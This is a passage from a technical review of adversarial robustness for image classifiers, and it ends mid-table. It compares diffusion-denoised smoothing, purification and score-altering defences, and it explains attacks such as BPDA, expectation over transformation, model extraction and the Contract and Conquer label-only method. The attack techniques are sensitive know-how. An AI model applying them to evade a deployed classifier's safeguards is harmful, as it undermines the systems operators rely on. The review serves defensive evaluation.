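The general denoiser outperformed one trained with surrogates by 18 points on ImageNet and 25 on CIFAR-10. It also did at least as well as a denoiser trained with full access to the classifier, although its 4-point lead on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues' autoencoder method certified 35.5% with ResNet-110 after about 5.8 billion training queries, ten points less than the diffusion model certified without any training queries.

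The classifier accounted for the rest of the rise to 71.1% on ImageNet, about 22 points. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) repeated the method with a classifier of intermediate quality, 81.35% accurate on clean images, and certified 61.0%. The ImageNet results do not show how much of the classifier's contribution came from its design and how much from its larger training set.

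On CIFAR-10, replacing ResNet-110 with a stronger network trained only on that dataset raised certified accuracy from 45.2% to 55.7%, so a better classifier helps even without more data. A vision transformer (ViT), a newer design that had also been trained on a larger dataset, reached 63.0%. These comparisons are approximate because the papers used different test samples. Two later groups also got lower results with the same kind of transformer, 57.0% and 55.6%, using 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000.

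Diffusion models are probably such good denoisers partly because they are large. The ImageNet model, for example, has 552 million parameters. Training on a wider range of noise levels also helps. Carlini and colleagues trained several versions of the CIFAR-10 model on different noise levels, then measured how often the transformer recognised images that had been noised at σ = 0.5 and denoised in one step. Its accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. This suggests that Salman and colleagues were mistaken to train a separate denoiser for each noise level.

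### Why one step can beat many

Carlini and colleagues found that, for smoothing, classifiers recognised images better after a single denoising step than after many, even though many small steps produce much sharper pictures. The standard many-step process adds fresh noise at every step, which destroys more of the original. The network then fills the gaps with plausible detail, so the result may be a sharp picture of a different object. A single step gives a blurred picture that is usually still faithful to the original.

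The fresh noise, rather than the number of steps, seems to lower accuracy. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic process that adds no noise and runs the diffusion model 35 times per image. With σ at 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% for the ordinary network, and from 50.8% to 54.0% for the transformer.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Purification*, explain the difference with an example. Suppose only two images exist, each a single number, −1 or +1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. For a noisy value of 0.5, a single denoising step returns the average of the two originals, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.46. The deterministic process returns +1, a real image. A classifier with its boundary at zero would give both outputs the same label, so the sharper output helps only if the classifier handles in-between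 images badly. That fits the CIFAR-10 results, where the stronger classifier gained much less.

Another remedy is to run the noisy many-step process several times for each noisy copy and take a vote. Lei and colleagues tested this method, DensePure, on ImageNet. With five votes it certified 64.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, against 61.0% for a single step, but at a radius of 1.0 it did worse (38.4% against 41.4%). Certifying one image took 52 minutes instead of about four. A paying customer would also need five times as many queries, whereas extra denoising steps without extra votes add only computing time.

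Even the single-step method takes some computing. At the speed Lei and colleagues measured on one data-centre graphics card, processing 100 noisy copies would take about 2.3 seconds. A site with 1,000 uploads a day would need the card for about 40 minutes a day and would also pay for the queries.

### The mismatch between denoised and clean images

The service learned from clean photographs, and denoised photographs are not quite the same. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (September 2025) examines this mismatch, known as covariate shift. If ε is the true noise, scaled to unit variance, and ε̂ is the network's estimate, the denoised image is

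x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

Any error in the estimate therefore remains in the image, multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew steadily with the noise level, both in pixel values and on a measure designed to match human perception.

The paper's remedy is to train the classifier on the worst of these errors. For each training image, the defender draws noise, adjusts it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and fine-tunes the classifier to label the resulting image correctly. This is adversarial training, except that the defender searches over the noise instead of changes to the image.

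The remedy therefore needs the classifier's gradients and weights, so a query-only defender cannot use it. A surrogate could supply approximate gradients, but the site still could not retrain the service.

The results show how much that missing access affects certified accuracy, which the table gives in percent. "Plain fine-tuning" means training the classifier on denoised images with ordinary random noise.

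| Dataset and radius | Unmodified classifier | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on the worst noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 23.0 | 42.8 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 62 | 68 | 74 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 54 | 59 | 64 |

The customer gives up about 18 points on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 12 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, most of the benefit comes from plain fine-tuning. The ImageNet test used only 100 images, so each difference of 5 or 6 points equals five or six images.

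### Tuning the denoiser instead

The site can still adjust its own half of the pipeline. Li and colleagues replaced the usual diffusion model with a consistency model, a network trained to reproduce the result of the deterministic many-step process in one step. They then fine-tuned it to make denoised images resemble the originals, without using the classifier.

Whether fine-tuning the consistency model helped depended on the measure of image similarity. On CIFAR-10 with a transformer as the classifier, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 59.8% with the untuned model. Fine-tuning it on pixel differences gave no improvement, but fine-tuning it on LPIPS, which compares two images by the internal features of a pretrained vision network, gave 62.4%. Fine-tuning the classifier instead gave 63.4%, so a customer without access to the classifier could get most of the same benefit by fine-tuning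 the consistency model.

LPIPS reintroduces a kind of surrogate, because its gradients come from a network the defender holds. But that network is general-purpose, so the defender doesn't have to guess which model resembles the hidden classifier.

Li and colleagues also compared their method with Diffusion Calibration, which fine-tunes a diffusion model using the gradients of one classifier. They used a Wide-ResNet as the surrogate for tuning, then applied the tuned model to other classifiers. With the transformer, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 57.2%, compared with 55.6% for an untuned single-step diffusion model, a difference of eight images out of 500. With ResNet-56, a smaller network, certified accuracy was 52.6% for the surrogate-tuned denoiser and 57.6% for the LPIPS-tuned one. A conventional surrogate thus seems to add little once the denoiser is strong.

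### Unfamiliar images and text-to-image models

The experiments used diffusion models trained on the same datasets that the test images came from. A customer with a different kind of image may not find a diffusion model trained on similar data, just as they may not find a suitable surrogate.

Choi and colleagues address this problem with a text-to-image model, which has learned from a much wider range of pictures. Their method needs no training images, only the class names. Many popular text-to-image models work on a compressed code and cannot take noisy pixels as input, so the researchers used DeepFloyd-IF, which works on pixels directly. It draws a small picture, then enlarges it with a second network. They used this second network as the denoiser because it is meant to add detail while preserving a picture's content.

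That network expects two inputs, a noisy large picture and an enlarged copy of the small one. Choi and colleagues supplied the same noisy image as both, with an empty text prompt. They set the time step for the second input to 1.8 times the value implied by the true noise level, because an enlarged copy would normally contain less fine detail. With σ at 0.25 and the general-purpose classifier CLIP, this correction raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from 25.2% to 29.6%.

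A customer with only query access could use the method up to this point. The method came close to a diffusion model trained on ImageNet itself, which certified 30.2% with CLIP. With ResNet-50, the method's denoiser certified 47.0% and the diffusion model certified 49.2%.

The remaining steps require more access to the classifier. Choi and colleagues generated a few example pictures from the class names and fine-tuned the denoiser on them. The loss passes through the classifier, so this step needs the classifier's gradients. They then fine-tuned the classifier too. For CLIP on ImageNet, fine-tuning the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 29.6% to 31.8%, and fine-tuning the classifier raised it to 34.2%. A customer could try using a surrogate to supply the gradients for fine-tuning the denoiser. Choi and colleagues instead suggest zeroth-order optimization for commercial services, but the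 customer would then have to pay for training queries again.

The defence still works poorly on specialised images, which limits its use to a hospital that wants to protect a diagnostic service. After both steps, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 11.0% on satellite photographs, 5.8% on skin lesions and 4.3% on diseased crops. This is partly because CLIP correctly classified only 21% to 43% of these images even without noise.

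### The cost to other tasks

A classifier can still label a heavily blurred image correctly, but the blurring may make distance measurements and object outlines inaccurate. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested diffusion denoising with DINOv2, a general vision network whose features support many tasks. They passed unattacked images through the denoiser once at a low noise level and once at a high one. The table gives results for the smallest version of DINOv2.

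| Task and measure | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy, %) | 94.89 | 95.54 | 80.60 |
| Segmentation (overlap with true outlines, %) | 79.26 | 79.03 | 61.30 |
| Image retrieval (mean average precision, %) | 84.46 | 83.82 | 62.03 |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Larger versions of DINOv2 were no better protected. The largest version's depth error rose by 57%, from 0.42 to 0.66. In one example, a boat vanished from the segmentation.

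On the diffusion model's standard noise schedule, the high setting corresponds to a σ of about 1.0, the strongest noise that Carlini and colleagues used. The low setting corresponds to about 0.02, which could certify a radius of at most about 0.07 even with 10,000 unanimous votes. It also gave little practical protection, since one attack reduced classification accuracy to 2.2%. Belousov and colleagues did not test the settings in between, such as 0.25, where a defender would most want to know how much performance suffers.

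The method needs no access to the model, so a customer could apply it to a depth or segmentation service. But the voting certificate covers only labels, so the customer would lose accuracy without gaining the guarantee.

### Guided denoising and variable noise

Two methods from 2025 try to lose less of the image for the same certified radius. In July, Shpilevskiy and colleagues proposed starting from pure noise and generating a picture that resembles the upload. At each of 20 steps, the program moves the network's current estimate part of the way towards the upload and adds fresh noise. The more it uses the upload, the more an attacker's changes can influence the result, so it keeps a running total of how much it has used the upload at each pixel. It calculates this total with a method from differential privacy, the mathematics of limiting how far a random output depends on its input. It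 stops using the upload once the total reaches what ordinary smoothing at the chosen σ would allow, so the usual radius formula still applies.

The evaluation used 250 ImageNet images and an unmodified classifier, relying only on the classifier's outputs. At σ = 1.0, the method did not improve on the single-step approach. At σ = 1.5, it raised the share of images certified with the right label from 38.4% to 44.8%, or to 46.8% with five votes per noisy copy. At σ = 2.0, the share rose from 26.8% to 31.2%, or to 32.0% with the extra votes. These figures include certificates of any radius, however small, so they do not show how many images the method protects at a useful radius.

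In December, Sun and colleagues put their theorem on variable noise into practice. A separate network, the variance estimator, chooses a σ for each image. Since an attacker could try to change that choice, the defender smooths the estimator too and certifies its output. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. The estimator adds about 60% to the computing time, but it runs on the defender's computer, so each upload needs no extra queries.

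Training the estimator takes queries because the defender must find which σ works best for each training image. With 100 noisy copies at each of three noise levels, the CIFAR-10 training set would take 15 million queries, or $15,000 at a tenth of a cent each. Sun and colleagues report that using a fifth of the training images works nearly as well, which would reduce the cost to about $3,000.

A query-only customer would get little for that money. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent.

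| Noise | Classifier | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | Unmodified | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | Unmodified | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Variable | Unmodified | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Variable | Fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Fixed noise with a σ of 0.5 certified more images than variable noise at every radius up to 1.5, even when the variable scheme had a fine-tuned classifier. Variable noise did better only at a radius of 2.0, which a σ of 0.5 cannot certify with 10,000 copies. For someone choosing a defence, this comparison matters more than the gains Sun and colleagues emphasise over an earlier variable-noise method, such as 60.6% against 55.8% at a radius of 0.5.

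### The best certified results in 2025 and 2026

The highest certified accuracies on ImageNet come from defenders who can train the classifier. Lei and colleagues removed the separate denoiser and trained one network to recognise noisy images directly, using the noise schedule of a diffusion model. Their network takes 1 minute 41 seconds to certify an image with 100,000 noisy copies, while the single-step diffusion method takes more than twice as long with 10,000.

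| Method | Access to the classifier | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Queries only | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | Trains its own | 500 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing*, 2025 | Gradients and weights | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |

The 74% at a radius of 0.5 is the highest figure, but it was measured on 100 test images, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. That range includes the 2022 result of 71.1%, which is still the best published figure at this radius for a defender limited to queries. The lead at a radius of 1.5 is too large to be chance.

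Methods without diffusion models need less computation but are still less accurate. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes one that is 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion pipelines and beats every other certified method in its ImageNet comparison except those pipelines. However, it uses a network's internal features, which a commercial service does not return. *LipNeXt* (2026) instead builds very large networks whose outputs provably cannot change quickly as the image changes. Its guarantees have no chance of error and don't require voting over thousands of copies of the image, but they are available only to someone who can build and train the classifier.

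## How attacks adapt to input transformations

A certificate covers every attack within its radius, including attacks not yet invented. Most input transformations have no certificate, so their designers report adversarial accuracy instead, which depends on the attacks they tried. In 2018 it became clear that many designers had tried attacks that were too weak.

### Hidden gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had argued that they withstood attackers who had the classifier's weights. Seven relied on hidden gradients, which kept gradient-based attacks from finding a useful direction but left the adversarial examples in place. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, under the conditions set in each original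 paper.

Five of the seven defences changed the image before the classifier received it. One group tested several transformations, including JPEG compression and quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean photographs. Neither of these has a useful derivative. Another defence resized and padded each image at random, so its gradient varied between runs. Thermometer encoding replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN replaced the image with a similar one that fit a generative model of natural images. Both used long iterative calculations, through which gradients tend to vanish or explode.

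| Transformation | Test images | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quilting, compression and similar | ImageNet | over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | handwritten digits | 70% to over 95% | 55% |

Adversarial training, which doesn't hide gradients, still had 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ limit used for PixelDefend and thermometer encoding (about 8/255). Adding thermometer encoding seemed to raise accuracy to 80%, but the new attack reduced that to 30%. The combination was weaker than adversarial training alone, probably because its designers had trained it against a weak attack.

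### Why a missing derivative does not stop an attacker

A defender who lacks the classifier's derivative can borrow one from a surrogate. An attacker who lacks the transformation's derivative can do much the same, and the surrogate is usually trivial. A useful transformation D has to leave ordinary pictures roughly as they were, so D(x) is close to x and its derivative is roughly that of the identity function, which is 1. The attacker runs the real pipeline forwards, then skips D on the way back:

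∇ₓ f(D(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = D(x)

Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.

Rounding shows why approximating a transformation D by the identity works. Suppose D rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels, spaced 1/7 apart. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere. If an attacker raises every value by 8/255, most values still round to the same level, but about 22% round to the next level and so jump by 1/7. The average change after rounding is therefore 22% of 1/7, or about 8/255, the same as before rounding. The identity gives the wrong change for each pixel but the right average, which is enough for an attack that adds up small effects over thousands of pixels.

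The attacker must use the approximation only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in place of the transformation on the forward pass, their attack on PixelDefend failed completely, because they were optimising against a different pipeline from the one PixelDefend actually used.

Against random transformations, the attacker targets the average result, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT). The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker draws several random versions of the transformation, computes a gradient for each and adjusts the image using the mean. The designers of the resizing defence had said that an attack over many more random patterns was computationally impossible. Their scheme has about 12,500 combinations of size and position, but the attacker needs only a small sample at each step. Athalye and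 colleagues counted an image as successful only if the classifier gave it the attacker's chosen label in ten out of ten trials, and the attack still worked.

Randomness can still protect a classifier if it is strong enough to change the average output, as the noise in randomized smoothing is. Resizing an image by a few per cent, by contrast, barely changes the classifier's input.

Defense-GAN held up best because of a flaw in how it worked in practice. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that its generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unaltered and misclassify them. The real version searched for the nearest generated image so imprecisely that it often changed them into images that were no longer adversarial, and a second attack using BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time.

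### What an uncertified accuracy is worth

A claim of robustness without a certificate is only as strong as the best attack tried against it. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask designers to finish by testing the defence against an adaptive attack, one built after the defence is fixed and with full knowledge of it. They also recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, its adversarial accuracy is 0%, although it would measure 50% under either attack alone.

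Some results show that an attack failed for reasons other than the model's robustness. An attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one without them, and an attacker with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed. Thermometer encoding failed the first check in its designers' own tests. The adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy against their attack with full access, but only 67% against adversarial examples computed on a different model.

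*One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) describes a later defence that uses a surrogate to hide gradients on purpose. It runs an attack on a separate, simpler network to add strong adversarial noise to each image, then classifies the result. Xiao and Zheng train the main classifier on images altered in the same way, which a customer with only query access could not do. BPDA succeeded when the inner attack ran for one or two steps but almost never when it ran for more than four, because approximation errors accumulate. They argue that a shortcut around those steps is very unlikely to exist. That may be right, but the difficulty of computing gradients is no reason to think that adversarial examples are rare.

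### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

The same problem arose with diffusion purification, in which the defender adds noise to an upload, runs a diffusion model over many steps to remove the noise, and classifies the cleaned image once. This resembles the certified diffusion pipeline but has no vote, so it provides no certificate. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, and reported an adversarial accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

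Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned such results because the usual attacks were often tailored to adversarial training. Using exact gradients through the whole purification process and averaging over many draws of the noise, *ADBM* (2024) then reported 45.83% for DiffPure, which is 25 points below the original claim and slightly below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training in 2018.

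Attackers had lacked exact gradients because computing them took too much memory. A purifier may run its network a hundred times per image, and ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every run. With gradient checkpointing, the attacker stores only a few of these results and recomputes the rest when needed, which takes longer but fits on one machine. Another option, which takes less computation, is to compute gradients through a surrogate for the purifier that uses fewer, longer steps. *NADD* (2026) describes this as the most precise of the approximations.

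The simple version of BPDA works less well against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG compression leave clean images nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. A designer who tried only BPDA could easily conclude that diffusion purification was robust.

*Shared Vulnerabilities* finds that purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often weaken or redirect the alteration. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random draws, and concluded that purifiers mainly evade attacks through randomness and cannot really remove the alteration. The *ADBM* results are consistent with this. When the purifier added no fresh noise during its 100 cleaning steps, adversarial accuracy was 41.21%, about 5 points lower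 than with fresh noise. A single step gave almost the same accuracy, 41.41%, so the other 99 steps added no robustness.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly confirmed the lower figures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) accepts that the early gains were overestimated. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, still tends to overstate the robustness of diffusion defences. It instead uses 200 attack steps with 20 noise draws each, or 4,000 passes through the purifier per image. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) likewise finds these defences particularly weak against attacks that use accurately computed gradients.

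Attackers can also exceed the usual size limits. *TARO* (2026) reports tests with DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes and limits them by a measure of visual similarity. Denoisers have trouble removing such changes because they look like natural variation. On CIFAR-10, both a DiffPure variant and single-step denoising fell to 0.0%. This result is consistent with the certificates for single-step denoising, which cover only small ℓ2 changes, but it shows that the same denoiser may offer little protection beyond them.

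Even a careful test can stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tests purifiers for the web pages that AI agents view, using an attack with exact gradients and averaged noise. Continuing the attack to 180 steps on 20 web-shop pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points (uncertainty range 2.5 to 30). With a perturbation limit of 128/255, enough to turn any pixel mid-grey, two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35% on ten pages. Lucky guesses or the rest of the page might explain these results, but the attack could also still have been getting stuck.

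### Copying the whole pipeline

All these attackers had the weights. A seller on the advertising site normally has only an account, which lets them upload pictures and see which ones the site blocks.

That is enough for model extraction. The seller's surrogate imitates the transformation, the service and any vote together, as one function. The surrogate is differentiable even if the real pipeline contains rounding or compression, so hiding the pipeline's gradients doesn't prevent extraction. A vote may help the seller, because it makes the answers more consistent and therefore easier to learn.

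Attackers who send queries directly can adapt too. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) summarises a 2023 study by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, which found that preprocessing made attacks seven times less effective if the attacker ignored it, but that attacks that took it into account easily overcame it.

The site can limit uploads per account and look for near-duplicates. It has a financial reason to do so, since a seller who votes over 100 noisy copies of each of 500 test pictures would cost the site about $50 at Amazon's prices.

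### Contract and Conquer

*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, March 2026) combines imitation and attack in a method with a mathematical guarantee. Most imitation methods aim to copy a classifier on all inputs, but this one copies it only around one image x.

The attacker starts with 10,000 spare images, selects the 299 most similar to x, and asks the target to label them. They train a small surrogate on these images and x, then attack the surrogate within a fixed ℓ∞ distance of x. If the resulting image z₁ also fools the target, the attack has succeeded. If not, the attacker adds z₁ and the target's label to the training set and trains the surrogate again. They then search around z₁, within a radius slightly less than the distance between x and z₁. The attacker repeats this cycle after each failure, correcting the surrogate where it disagreed with the target and shrinking the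 search region.

The guarantee depends on how far the surrogate's answers can change over a short distance. Let r be the initial search radius and c the factor, below 1, by which each step shrinks. Let G be a limit on how quickly the surrogate's probabilities can change with ℓ∞ distance. Assume that on every training image the surrogate agrees with the target, and that its top probability leads the next by more than 2m. Assume also that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round. The method then finds an adversarial example for the target by the first round j in which

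c^(j−1) · r ≤ m/G

The proof compares two successive images, z_(j−1) and z_j. By round j they are so close that each of the surrogate's probabilities differs by less than m between them, so the surrogate gives both the same label. That label is wrong, because z_j fools the surrogate. The attacker has already trained the surrogate to agree with the target on z_(j−1), so the target must have given z_(j−1) the wrong label too.

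Chistyakova and Pautov do not report m or G, so readers cannot calculate the guaranteed number of rounds for their experiments. That number may well have exceeded the attacker's query budget. They used r = 0.125 and c = 0.99. If m is 0.1 and changing every pixel value by 1/255 can halve one of the surrogate's probabilities, which is plausible for an ordinary network, then G is at least 127 and the guarantee takes effect after about 500 rounds. On ImageNet the attacker had 500 queries and used 300 of them before the first round.

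The method still worked in practice. Each row of the table shows average results over 100 images when the target returned only labels. GeoDA, an earlier label-only attack, was the closest competing method by ℓ∞ distance.

| Target | Success | Queries | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | GeoDA's ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100% | 488 | 0.153 | 35.1 | 0.180 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 100% | 489 | 0.165 | 49.3 | 0.190 |
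| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 291 | 0.061 | 2.7 | 0.071 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 490 | 0.070 | 21.6 | 0.071 |

These alterations are large. A distance of 0.153 is about 39/255, nearly five times the common benchmark limit of 8/255, and the ImageNet averages exceed the stated search radius of 0.125. Several older attacks also succeeded every time on ImageNet, so the improvement is in distance, not success rate. The targets were undefended classifiers, and a pipeline with a good denoiser might force the attacker to alter the image more.

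### What the guarantee means for a defender

The theorem applies to any target that gives consistent labels, including a service that transforms its inputs. It does not use the target's gradients, so hiding them does not violate its assumptions. An uncertified defence therefore works only if the surrogate learns poorly or there are few adversarial examples to find, and its designers have proved neither.

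A guaranteed attack is compatible with a guaranteed defence because the attack's guarantee holds only if the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round. Suppose that a valid certificate covers the whole search region. The target then gives the right label at every point the attacker tries, and the surrogate has to learn those labels. As the steps shrink, the limit on the surrogate's gradients forces it to give the right label throughout the small region that remains. The attack on the surrogate then fails, so the theorem does not apply. The attack can also fail in this way on a fragile target if the shrinking search happens to settle in a safe area, so a failed attack does not prove that the target is robust.

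The two guarantees concern very different regions. On a 224 by 224 colour image, changing every value by 0.125 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 48. A pipeline can have a certified radius of 0.5 around a photograph and still misclassify an altered version at a distance of 35.

### Choosing a surrogate and keeping a defence secret

An attacker who cannot make hundreds of uploads can use a public surrogate, but has to choose between ordinary and robust ones. Djilani and colleagues ran transfer and query attacks on ImageNet classifiers at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Against Swin-L, a large adversarially trained network, the BASES attack succeeded on 1.26% of images with ordinary surrogates and on 12.55% after the attacker added a robust one. Against an undefended ResNet-50, ordinary surrogates did better, with a success rate of 81.08% compared with 17.94% for robust ones. This may be partly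 because the gradients of robust networks were more similar to each other than to those of ordinary networks.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran experiments with nine attacks and 181 models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. The best attack using an undefended surrogate lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack using a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.19. Designers who test only against attacks that use undefended surrogates can therefore greatly overestimate how well a defence works.

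This suggests that a defender should not reveal that it has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues tested the idea with two game-theoretic models. In one, both sides choose at the same time whether to use a defended model, and in the other, the attacker learns the defender's choice first. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but only by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet.

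Secrecy has little effect because a sensible attacker already assumes that there is a defence. With one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet, the attacker's best strategy under secrecy was to use a defended surrogate 95% of the time. The defender gained from secrecy only by leaving the model undefended 22% of the time, so that the attacker couldn't be sure it was defended, and few companies would do that for a gain of a third of a percentage point.

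These studies mostly concern adversarially trained models. An ordinary service behind a denoiser might respond more like a robust network or an ordinary one, so the site should test its pipeline with both robust and ordinary surrogates.

### Altering the scores

Some defenders change the scores they return rather than the input image. Many query attacks make a small change to the image and keep it if it reduces the correct class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class. Misleading scores make these attacks waste queries.

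Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, choose the misleading scores by optimisation. Their method keeps the top label fixed and looks for nearby scores whose gradient points away from the true one. It calculates the target direction from

−JᵀJ ∇_z f

where f is the true lead, z is the list of raw class scores and J contains the derivatives of those scores with respect to every pixel. The method therefore needs the model's own gradients. A provider could use it, at a cost of about 15% more computing time, but a customer could not. The customer could try taking J from a surrogate, though the scores might then mislead an attacker much less.

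Two older defences use only the classifier's scores. Random logit scaling (RLS) multiplies the raw scores by a random factor, and Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) adjusts them so that an attacker's progress looks like failure. The table shows how often the Square attack, a random search, succeeded within 1,000 queries. The last column gives the success rate for the better of two versions of the attack that Javeri and colleagues adapted to such defences.

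| Defence | Needs the model's gradients | CIFAR-10, ordinary attack | ImageNet, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.38% | – |
| RLS | No | 47.31% | 36.19% |
| AAA | No | 43.41% | 40.53% |
| Gradient confusion | Yes | 30.71% | 30.12% |

The adapted attacks were not a severe test of gradient confusion. One averages the scores from repeated queries, which does not help against a defence that always returns the same scores for the same image. The ordinary ℓ∞ attack had already succeeded on 33.83% of images on the same ImageNet network, so adapting it does not seem to have helped.

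The measured gradients also suggest that a patient attacker would still make progress. On ten ImageNet images, the angle between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the altered scores was often near 50 degrees, and all the reported angles were below 90 degrees. Moving in a direction 50 degrees off still reduces the correct class's lead, but more slowly. Javeri and colleagues prove that the attacker misjudges at least a fraction of small steps equal to the angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 28% at 50 degrees. Their other theorem attributes the slowdown to gradients that point in opposing directions, which would require angles above 90 degrees.

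An attacker can also ignore the scores. Gradient confusion leaves every top label unchanged, so an image that fooled the classifier before still fools it. Transfer attacks and label-only attacks such as Contract and Conquer are unaffected. Sellers on the advertising site see only whether a picture appears, so altered scores would not affect them. If the site's provider adopted gradient confusion, certificates based on top labels would remain valid, but a customer such as the site would be misled in the same way as an attacker if it estimated gradients from the scores to train a denoiser.

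## Building the defence with little or no training data

Most of the denoisers discussed so far were trained on tens of thousands of images like the ones they later cleaned. The advertising site has an archive of such pictures, but a clinic that has just subscribed to a diagnostic service may have only a few hundred scans. The service's supplier may also refuse to share its training images because they are private, valuable or too large to send.

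Two methods address this shortage, and both can start by extracting a surrogate from the hidden model. DE-CROP trains a denoiser on a few real images and provides certificates. DBMA trains on synthetic images only and has no certificate, so the only evidence for it is from tests against particular attackers.

### Training a denoiser on 500 images

*DE-CROP* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022) tested denoised smoothing with only 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, which is 500 images split equally among the classes. With ResNet-110 as the target and σ at 0.25, a denoiser trained on these images with the stability loss certified only 4.6% of test images at a radius of 0.25. The denoiser had overfitted to its few training images and did not clean new ones well.

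The usual remedies for overfitting, penalising large weights and randomly cropping and flipping the pictures, raised the figure slightly, to 9.2%. Stronger distortions gave worse results than none, perhaps because the classifier mislabels heavily distorted pictures, which gives the denoiser a wrong training signal.

DE-CROP instead makes two new images from each original x. The first, the boundary image x_b, is an adversarial example, altered just enough to change the classifier's label. To make the second, the interpolated image, the defender mixes the classifier's raw scores for x and x_b:

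target scores = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x_b)

The defender then adjusts the pixels of x until the classifier's scores match the target. Both new images look like the original to a person, but the classifier responds to them differently, which gives the denoiser more varied examples. The defender makes the images once, before training, so they add little computing time.

The training loss has four parts:

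L = L_lc − 4·L_cs + 4·L_mmd + L_dd

L_lc is the stability loss on the original images. L_cs is the cosine similarity between the scores for each original and the scores for its two new versions after noising and denoising. It has a minus sign because higher similarity is better. L_mmd is the maximum mean discrepancy between the set of denoised new images and the set of originals, measured on the classifier's internal features. L_dd comes from a discriminator, a small extra network that learns to tell clean images from denoised ones by the same features. The denoiser trains on the reversed gradient of this loss, so it learns to produce images that the discriminator can't tell apart from clean ones.

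The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with full access to the classifier.

| Training on 500 images | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
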